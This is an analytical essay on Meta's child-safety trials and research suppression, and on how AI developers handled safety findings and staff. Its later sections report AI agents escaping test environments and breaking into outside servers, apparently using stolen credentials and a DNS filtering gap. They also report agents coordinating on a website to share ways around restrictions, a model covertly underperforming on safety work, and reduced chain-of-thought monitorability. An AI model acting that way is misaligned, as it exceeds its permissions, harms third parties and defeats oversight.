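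Megan O'Neill, a California deputy attorney general, centered her opening statement on the contrast between Meta's files and its public statements. Ruwitch (2026), in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, reports that she cited a 2016 email that gave "teen time spent" as the overall goal for Instagram. She also described a study called "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", which found that people who start younger are more likely to stay and to generate revenue. Meta called the states' claims unsubstantiated and defended its record by citing enhanced privacy settings for teenagers and a timer that reminds them to close Instagram after an hour.

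Meta also tried to stop Béjar from testifying. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused and called the attempt a "Hail Mary". Béjar told the jury that the company's own studies had found young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than it acknowledged publicly. Part of the gap arose because the BEEF survey counted people, while Meta's published rates counted views. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*, Béjar also said that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first, and that "you just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids". The last remark is an opinion about Zuckerberg's character that the studies can neither support nor refute.

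The parties settled in the trial's second week, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states and a few other jurisdictions. According to *$17 Billion and Counting*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, Meta will pay only 70% of this unless competitors accept similar limits for young users. The guaranteed part is therefore about $12 billion, or $1.2 billion a year. The yearly payment is about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit, which was $60 billion according to Friedman (2026), *Tennessee to receive $750M of $17B Facebook, Instagram settlement*. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called it "hardly a body blow".

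Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, and to offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. An injunction bars it from making further misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and can speak directly to the attorneys general. New Mexico and Florida did not join, and Florida is still pursuing its own case.

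Meta continues to deny wrongdoing. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said the company knew that the states "have them dead to rights", as Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta struggled to overcome damning testimony before record US settlement*, report. The settlement is poor evidence of that, because so much money was at stake. An initial calculation put the maximum penalty at about $1.4 trillion. If Meta had really expected to pay that much after a defeat, it would have saved money on average by settling for $17.1 billion as long as it saw more than a 1.2% chance of losing:

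17.1 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.012.

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that legal experts thought a penalty of that size unlikely, if not impossible. But even at $200 billion, which California's attorney general told Ruwitch might be appropriate, the threshold is only about 9%. So a company fairly confident of winning could still have chosen to settle. The states also had reason to settle, because Meta would probably have appealed any large award, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court.

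### Research after the leak

The trials dealt mostly with research from before Haugen's disclosures, but other evidence concerns what happened to research afterwards. By October 2021 Facebook had begun to limit which internal documents its staff could open, and Vanian reports that it later clamped down on its research teams. According to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, Boland has said that the teams once worked with relative freedom and apparently no longer do. He was describing the recent change as a former executive, and it is hard to know how large the change was without a count of the harm studies Meta ran before and after 2021.

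In September 2025 two former researchers on Meta's virtual reality products gave the Senate more specific accounts. Savage (2025), *Statement of Cayce Savage*, says that she worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023 and led its research on young people's safety in virtual reality. She told senators that the company had instructed her not to study the kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. The other, Jason Sattizahn, said that Meta had ordered him to erase evidence about the solicitation of children in Germany. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* reports that the missing or altered research allegedly showed sexual harassment, grooming and violence against children as young as ten.

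In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn thanked five other current and former Meta researchers for taking part in the disclosure. Six people are harder to dismiss than one, though all six chose to come forward. A claim that evidence was erased is also hard to check, because the best proof would be the erased evidence itself.

The most direct evidence comes from four documents that Meta tried to keep out of a lawsuit by the District of Columbia. In these documents, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, Meta's researchers told one another what the company's lawyers had advised. Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes their contents:

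- Two concern advice to remove parts of research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
- One is about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits.
- One is about advice on a presentation, meant for executives, on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

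These are researchers' accounts of what the lawyers told them, so the lawyers may have put it more carefully. But Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that a spokesperson called them "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. That may be true, but it would be a more serious problem if lawyers persuaded researchers to drop studies or narrow their questions, because the findings would never be produced.

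More documents became public in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta had an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, who has linked social media to declining mental health, while it was rebuffing its own employees' efforts to study the effect on teenagers' health. Meta was entitled to argue that Haidt was wrong, and many psychologists disagreed with him without its encouragement, but it would have had a much better answer to him if it had run and published those studies.

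### Whether the lawyers' advice was privileged

Meta argued that attorney-client privilege protected the four documents. The privilege keeps a client's requests for legal advice and the lawyer's answers confidential so that the two can speak frankly. It does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct.

On 23 October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams applied that exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She wrote that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work to reduce Meta's liability while it already faced related lawsuits. She found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on advice to engage in misconduct, a much lower standard than proof, and said that whether Meta had in fact done so was not a question before her. She rejected the District's argument that Meta had lost its privilege when Clegg,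 in an October 2021 interview, denied that the company commissioned research and then hid results it disliked. Williams ruled that a general public statement did not reveal any particular legal advice.

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to intervene, with support from business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The court declined on 16 July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). That test is hard to meet, so the appeal judges may have declined without agreeing with Williams.

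Federal judges in California have been more sympathetic to Meta on the exception, and less so on other points:

- In December 2025 a judge refused to stop a former researcher from sharing information that Meta considered privileged, according to Eslinger (2025), in *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses*.
- In January 2026 a judge found that the exception for crime and fraud did not cover certain documents about research on young users, according to Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*.
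- In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ruled that messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged, but told Meta to produce the original deck. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported the order.
- In August 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar Sattizahn from testifying about lawyers' interference with his work. She regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which is not privileged, though she protected one document that consisted entirely of legal opinion.

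Gonzalez Rogers also doubted that Sattizahn's research was relevant, because it concerned virtual reality while the states were suing over social media. A judge in Los Angeles had already restricted his testimony there. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports an example she used to explain her approach to privilege. If a researcher writes report A and a lawyer has it changed to A1, the lawyer's message may be confidential, but the researcher can still tell the jury what was in A.

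Kang's order had a similar effect. If other courts follow these two judges, a company's lawyers will be able to keep their comments on a study confidential, but usually not the study itself. The only reliable way for executives to keep a damaging result out of court will then be not to run the study.

### Whether liability discourages research

A high-ranking Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research. He said he had seen during a famous leak how such work could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Vanian writes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have hired many researchers to study how their products affect people and publish the findings, but that after Meta lost two trials in a week, they have to ask whether it is in their interest to keep paying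 for such work. Eberly adds in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that executives may limit what their staff study, write down or share.

Skrmetti blames Meta's public statements instead. He told NewsChannel 5 that many documents showed Meta knew its product was harming children's mental health while it was making many statements to the public (*Largest Big Tech settlement in Tennessee*). If he is right, Meta could have done the same research without much legal trouble by being honest about the results. Skrmetti brought the case, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation to one in which lawsuits like his lead companies to do less research.

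The New Mexico verdict supports much of the analyst's argument. Jurors considered whether named executives had misled the public, and a company that describes its findings accurately is unlikely to lose on that question. But they also considered what Meta knew and failed to disclose, which makes his advice risky. A company that finds a serious danger, keeps the finding private and goes on reassuring parents is doing roughly what the jury punished Meta for. He was right that people had misread the leaked surveys, and many left out the condition attached to "one in three teen girls". Publishing the whole survey in 2019, including how few girls had answered, would have made that mistake less likely.

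Doing less research would have protected Meta from this part of New Mexico's case better than keeping its findings secret, because Meta could not have hidden what it did not know. But it would not have ended the case, because the state gathered evidence with its own undercover accounts, and Biedscheid's nuisance ruling concerned the platforms' effects on young people, which outside experts can also study.

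Ignorance would have been a weak defence in the Los Angeles trial. Under US negligence law, a manufacturer can generally be liable for dangers it should have known about, including those that reasonable testing would have revealed. Some of the most damaging exhibits also did not come from harm research. Meta would have written memos about winning over "tweens" and measured how long they stayed even if it had never hired a well-being researcher. Knowledge probably mattered more to the punitive damages, which were half of the award, because California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud. For those damages, a company that had studied the harm and done nothing would be worse off than one that had been careless.

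COPPA gives companies the clearest reason not to check whether users are under 13. The law applies to a service aimed at the general public when the company has actual knowledge that a user is under 13, so a company that avoids finding out may avoid the duty to get a parent's consent. The settlement removes much of that advantage for Meta. According to Baker Donelson, Meta must build a system to detect users under 13, set annual targets for removing them and report the results to the auditor.

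Companies therefore gain less legal protection from ignorance than the critics of these verdicts fear, but the District of Columbia documents suggest that Meta's lawyers saw internal research as a risk worth reducing. They were advising a company that already faced lawsuits, and a lawyer in that position worries more about research being used as evidence than about what a jury might think of a missing study in ten years. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, makes a related point about delay. Large penalties usually arrive years after a product has spread, so the executives who decide against a study may have left before the company pays.

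AI developers may be more exposed to liability than Meta was. Olson reports that legal experts think Section 230 does not apply to AI, because models create their own content. She also expects records of internal warnings and testing to influence judges and juries. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* already draws on both March verdicts to analyse a lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life against OpenAI. A developer that fixes the problems its researchers find can use their work in court as evidence of reasonable care. If executives do not expect to fix the problems, each new study gives plaintiffs more evidence, and the company's lawyers have good reason to advise against the research.

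## How AI developers have treated unwelcome safety findings

Well before the 2026 verdicts against Meta, staff at frontier AI developers were complaining about how their employers treated safety research. Many of the best-known disputes have been at OpenAI, and several have been at Anthropic. The complaints often resemble those of Facebook's integrity staff. To see whether the companies behaved alike, it helps to ask in each case whether someone made a specific finding, whether it reached the people who could act on it, whether they changed a decision because of it, and whether the team survived.

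Instagram's like counts are a useful comparison. The researchers had done the work and had the chief executive's attention, but Instagram added only an optional setting that very few people used.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has closed or merged a safety team several times. In 2023 it announced the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged the team 20% of its computing power. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

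| Team | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved after its leaders left | May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness, on preparing for AI as capable as people | Ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded after 16 months | February 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Moved under an executive who also runs research | July 2026 |
| Preparedness, on catastrophic risks | Work split among existing teams; OpenAI denies disbanding it | End of July 2026 |

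Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI moved the Mission Alignment team's members to other divisions when the team ended. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company within months.

The July 2026 reorganisation was larger. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, left.

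The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper and OpenAI seem to agree that staff in separate groups now do the work, and to disagree mainly about whether they still count as a team. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the changes would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech.

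Facebook had explained the break-up of Civic Integrity in much the same way, and the explanation has some merit in both cases. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may notice a problem months before launch, and a separate team's reports may go unread. But a safety manager who wants to delay a model now answers to an executive who is also responsible for producing it. OpenAI did keep one head of safety over all the catastrophic risks, whereas Facebook's work on political harm lost its dedicated leader.

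OpenAI's Preparedness team had already changed leaders several times. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team and later stepped down to become an intern elsewhere in the company. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran it for about five months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists others who left OpenAI that year, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

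It is hard to say how much of this turnover was about safety. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left OpenAI in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including people in charge of revenue and applications. A company losing senior staff everywhere would lose some from its safety teams too. To distinguish safety-related departures from general turnover, outsiders would need OpenAI to publish how long safety staff stay compared with other researchers.

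No public evidence links any of these reorganisations to a particular finding that executives disliked. The reorganisations show that OpenAI's safety teams often did not last, but they are weak evidence that executives ignored the teams' work. In early August 2026, just after the reported split of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This is some evidence to the contrary, since someone at OpenAI had still measured the danger and persuaded executives to act on it.

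### Complaints about publishing and products

When Brundage left in 2024, he also wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of very capable AI. He told Fortune that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on his account.

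This closely resembles the complaint about policy review at Facebook. But Facebook's communications and policy staff could stop product changes, while Brundage and Kokotajlo described limits on what outsiders could read. Executives may still read and act on a study they refuse to publish. Brundage also thanked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for comments on drafts of his farewell post, so he does not seem to have left on bad terms.

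After a major security incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo he had written about protecting the company's models and research secrets from espionage. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so, and OpenAI later fired him. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for going over his managers' heads, which would make other employees less willing to do the same.

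Two more disputes came in one week in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the company's investigation.

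That same week Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and explained why in a New York Times essay. According to the essay's title, OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes. In her two years at the company, she had helped shape its safety policies and how it built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she left over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. She did not object to ads as such, and accepted that models are expensive to run. But she said users had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose, and she worried that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. According to The Decoder, she compared this to Facebook, which made strong promises about privacy and weakened them under pressure from its advertising business.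 She did not trust OpenAI to keep its own promises.

Facebook's history gives some support to Hitzig's comparison, which is about incentives, because its executives refused or weakened some changes that reduced use. But she was predicting OpenAI's behavior, not measuring it as the integrity researchers had measured Facebook's. OpenAI could test part of her prediction by keeping a random group of users free of ads, then checking whether users who see ads get different product advice from the model and spend longer in conversation.

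### The escapes of summer 2026

Much of the best evidence that AI developers will act on unwelcome findings comes from accidents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its models around the same time.

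OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks and announced new monitoring in August. According to Fortune (2026), software alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must immediately pause the training run or test.

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements were introduced, an agent in a training run sought information from the internet, which it was not supposed to have. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI called the incident less serious than the earlier ones but decided not to restart the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses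 training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

At OpenAI, the researchers' finding reached executives within days, and the executives stopped work on the company's most important product. Facebook's integrity staff rarely got such a clear response. The nearest equivalent was probably the break-the-glass measures, which Facebook reinstated only after people had stormed the Capitol, whereas OpenAI stopped work after an incident that had done little known damage.

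The pause hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, however. ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to other businesses kept running, so the company lost time rather than customers. OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to act. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers could expose it to lawsuits or criminal charges, and customers will not want to give such an agent access to their own systems. Stopping its agents from escaping therefore makes them easier to sell, whereas Facebook risked making its product less popular when it demoted divisive posts.

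OpenAI has published a fair amount about these problems. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that one of the company's models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI also let four outside organisations begin assessments inside the company that month, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

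### What OpenAI disclosed late, or acted on less

Some disclosures came late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI knew in June, it withheld the breach from the government for about three months, including the weeks when it was publicly explaining the Hugging Face break-in. If it found out much later, its monitoring failed to detect a breach of a health portal. The second explanation is more forgivable, but it would mean that OpenAI's published cases were an incomplete list of what its agents had done.

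Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised similar doubts in a letter to Altman on 9 September 2026. He wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site for weeks to communicate with one another and share ways around their restrictions. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew of this by June and took steps to cut off access. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

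Those are the right questions for finding out whether warnings reached the people in charge. But the letter's claims are allegations, and Blumenthal was promoting his own bill to require independent audits. The remark in Time came from one unnamed employee, who may have had much smaller incidents in mind.

The letter also describes a case in which OpenAI published an unwelcome finding about a model but released the model anyway. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Researchers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the model learns to leave things out of that reasoning, researchers are less likely to catch problems in time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told Fortune in August that the company knew of this danger and had designed its training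 to reduce it.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to think that Astra was safe enough, and it was more open about the drawback than Facebook was about the effects of MSI. Still, the finding had little visible influence on the launch. Three weeks before the September pause, OpenAI released a model that it said was harder to monitor. A company can therefore quickly stop a training run after an escape and still accept a lot of risk when it has a finished product to sell.

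### Three dismissals

About a month after Astra's release, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. The three said in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

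OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that the AI safety researchers it had fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. An AI developer needs to protect secrets from rivals and foreign governments, and a researcher who works with outside auditors could easily reveal too much by mistake. But it is hard to judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the three disclosed, or whether OpenAI had dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches.

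The effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motive. The researchers said the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged people from speaking freely. A safety researcher who does not know what Korbak did wrong will probably tell an auditor less than the rules allow, to be safe. OpenAI could reduce that risk by telling at least its own staff which kinds of information the three should not have shared. Facebook made a related choice when it limited what employees could open after Haugen copied its documents. That made another leak less likely but probably also made it harder for researchers to learn from one another.

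### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic says it takes safety more seriously than its competitors do, and some of its founders left OpenAI over concerns about how that company was run. But Anthropic's own staff have criticised it publicly. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted by 10News, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to ensure an organisation's principles really guided its actions.

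Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI, also resigned in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

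These are serious warnings from people who knew the companies well, but Sharma and Coxon objected mainly to the direction of the whole company or industry, rather than to executives shelving a study. A developer could act on every finding from its safety staff and still deserve Coxon's criticism if it was building something too dangerous to build at that speed. The four questions are less useful for judging such complaints.

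北京商报 reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had escaped the test environment. An outside partner had misconfigured the network, and Claude models reached real servers. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Anthropic told the two affected companies, which had not noticed. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

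Three escapes in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. A single escape can do a lot of damage, so what the model did once it was out matters more than this rate, which sounds reassuring in the same way Facebook's prevalence figures did. More encouragingly, Anthropic searched old records for problems that nobody outside had complained about, told the victims and added staff, though this was again the kind of problem that a company has commercial reasons to fix.

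Anthropic said it did not need to pause as OpenAI had in August, because its guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that would make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the three escapes cast some doubt on the claim, though it could answer that the fault was in its partner's network.

Much less is public about how Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams or xAI respond to findings by their own staff. However, researchers have measured a change in what Google DeepMind publishes.

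### What AI companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help pick out the papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

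The researchers counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439, or about one in eight. Companies wrote 383 of these and universities wrote 795. For most of the analysis, the researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Far fewer dealt with what happened once people were using them. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found that only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or factual errors. No paper from either group covered addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them.

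Individual subjects differ more than these averages show. The table shows the papers on each subject as a share of each group's total, which was 1,527 for the companies and 3,578 for the universities after the adjustment for authorship.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 0.5% | 1.5% |
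| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion, addiction and flattery | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, but only about a third as large a share to misinformation. This is roughly what we would expect if companies prefer research that improves their products. A more accurate model is easier to sell, while a study of how people use the model to spread lies mostly brings bad publicity. But the numbers are small (24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation), and the two groups devoted nearly the same share to behaviour, the subject closest to Facebook's harm research.

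Searching by keyword is also a crude way to find this research. It can count a paper that mentions hospitals without studying how doctors use AI, and miss one that studies emotional dependence without using any of the listed words. The researchers left out system cards, the reports companies publish on a model's risks when they release it, so the companies' output was larger than these figures suggest. The sample also ends more than a year before the escapes of 2026.

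A more basic limit of counting publications is that it doesn't show whether a company kept a study private or never did one. Someone counting Facebook's published papers in 2020 would have found its paper on social comparison but none of the Instagram surveys. Strauss and colleagues think companies have good commercial reasons to keep such data private, including the risk of lawsuits. They noticed that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite a report that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. But Google DeepMind was also shifting from research towards making a commercial product, Gemini, so its staff may have had less time to write papers.

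The paper also describes Meta's decision to loosen its rules so that its chatbots could engage in explicit romantic role-play. Meta did this even though families had sued Character.ai, a start-up, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. That warning came from outside Meta, and it is unclear whether any of the company's researchers had studied the risk beforehand.

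### How far the comparison with Facebook holds

The clearest cases give different answers to the four questions.

| Finding | Did it reach decision-makers? | What changed | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: hiding like counts reduced negative comparison | Yes | An optional setting | The team lost its funding |
| OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes | A two-week pause and new monitoring | Preparedness work split up; a researcher who dealt with the auditor dismissed, for disputed reasons |
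| OpenAI: an agent escaped in September | Yes | Training and evaluation paused until 1 October | No change reported |
| OpenAI: Astra was harder to monitor | Very probably, since OpenAI published it | OpenAI released it anyway | No change reported |
| Anthropic: three escapes in outside tests | Yes | Non-essential training paused | About 150 engineers moved to safety and reliability |

The AI developers made larger and faster changes than Facebook usually did, at least after an escape. One likely reason is that safety research can make an AI product better. Customers want an agent that follows instructions and stays out of other people's computers, so safety and sales teams often want the same thing. Facebook's researchers had a harder time arguing for changes because the posts they wanted to demote were often the ones that kept people on the site.

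That advantage does not extend to every kind of harm. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and a less flattering version would be better for lonely people but would shorten their conversations by 5%. A researcher who found this would be in almost the same position as the team that tested demoting posts rated "bad for the world". Advertising would make the position worse, because the company would lose revenue with every shorter conversation. Hitzig's warning is most relevant to harms like this, and none of the cases in the table shows how OpenAI would respond to one.

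AI executives also talk about danger far more openly than Facebook's did. Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they do not reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Axios reports that the leading companies have signed a joint letter about pacing the development of advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a somewhat slower pace. By contrast, Mosseri told reporters that Instagram's effect on teenagers was probably "quite small". It is presumably easier to bring bad news to an executive who has already said publicly that the product could be catastrophic.

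But a general warning does a company little harm, and may even make its product sound impressive. The Australian government needed to know about one particular breach, and Altman's openness about risk did not help it find out sooner. The warnings also have not stopped the competition that Coxon described. According to Axios, the companies have taken measures such as slowing some releases, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping.

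Social media and AI companies are most alike in what they can measure. They can count users and revenue every day, and executives notice at once if a safety measure reduces either. Investors were watching those figures too at OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, when its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Harm usually takes longer to appear and is less certain. Facebook's researchers spent years arguing about whether Instagram made girls unhappy, and it may take as long to learn how years of confiding in a chatbot affect people.

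An escape is unusual because it happens on a known date and leaves records. Even so, the companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice, and it took outside researchers to publicise the German website. The developers hold most of the evidence, as Facebook did. The cases therefore give some reason for optimism about sudden accidents that also threaten the developer's business, but much less about gradual harm to users from a product that sells well.

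These cases are not a representative sample. People who resign in protest have more reason to speak publicly than researchers whose managers accept their recommendations. Companies also choose which incidents to describe, and may prefer those they handled well or that would have become public anyway. These two biases point in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

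The selection also makes it risky to rank the developers. OpenAI may appear so often because it treats safety staff worse than its rivals do, because it is larger and better known, or because it publishes more of its failures. A developer that ran few tests and disclosed nothing would have far fewer known problems. To compare the companies fairly, an outsider would need a full list of each company's serious safety findings over the same period, including when executives learned of each one and what they did next.

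## Whether outside checks would stop findings being shelved

Findings stalled at Facebook for four reasons that an outside check might address. Public policy staff could object to a fix during policy review. Nobody outside the company had to receive the results. Executives could break up a research team whenever they wanted. And employees who thought the public should know about the findings mostly had to leak them. Haugen could lawfully report to the SEC, but the SEC protects investors, so her lawyers presented research on teenagers and violence as evidence that Facebook had misled shareholders.

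AI developers now face more formal scrutiny than Facebook did in 2020. Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the EU regulates both AI models and large platforms, and some developers let outside evaluators examine their internal evidence.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, replaced a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch". Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

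Both terms have narrow definitions. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident where it does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Most kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been killed or injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

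Large AI developers must send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, usually every three months, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). This duty covers risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. An internal study may therefore have to be reported even if nothing has gone wrong, but only if it is about catastrophic risk. Facebook had no such duty for any of its research. However, AI developers write the summaries themselves, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public may never see them.

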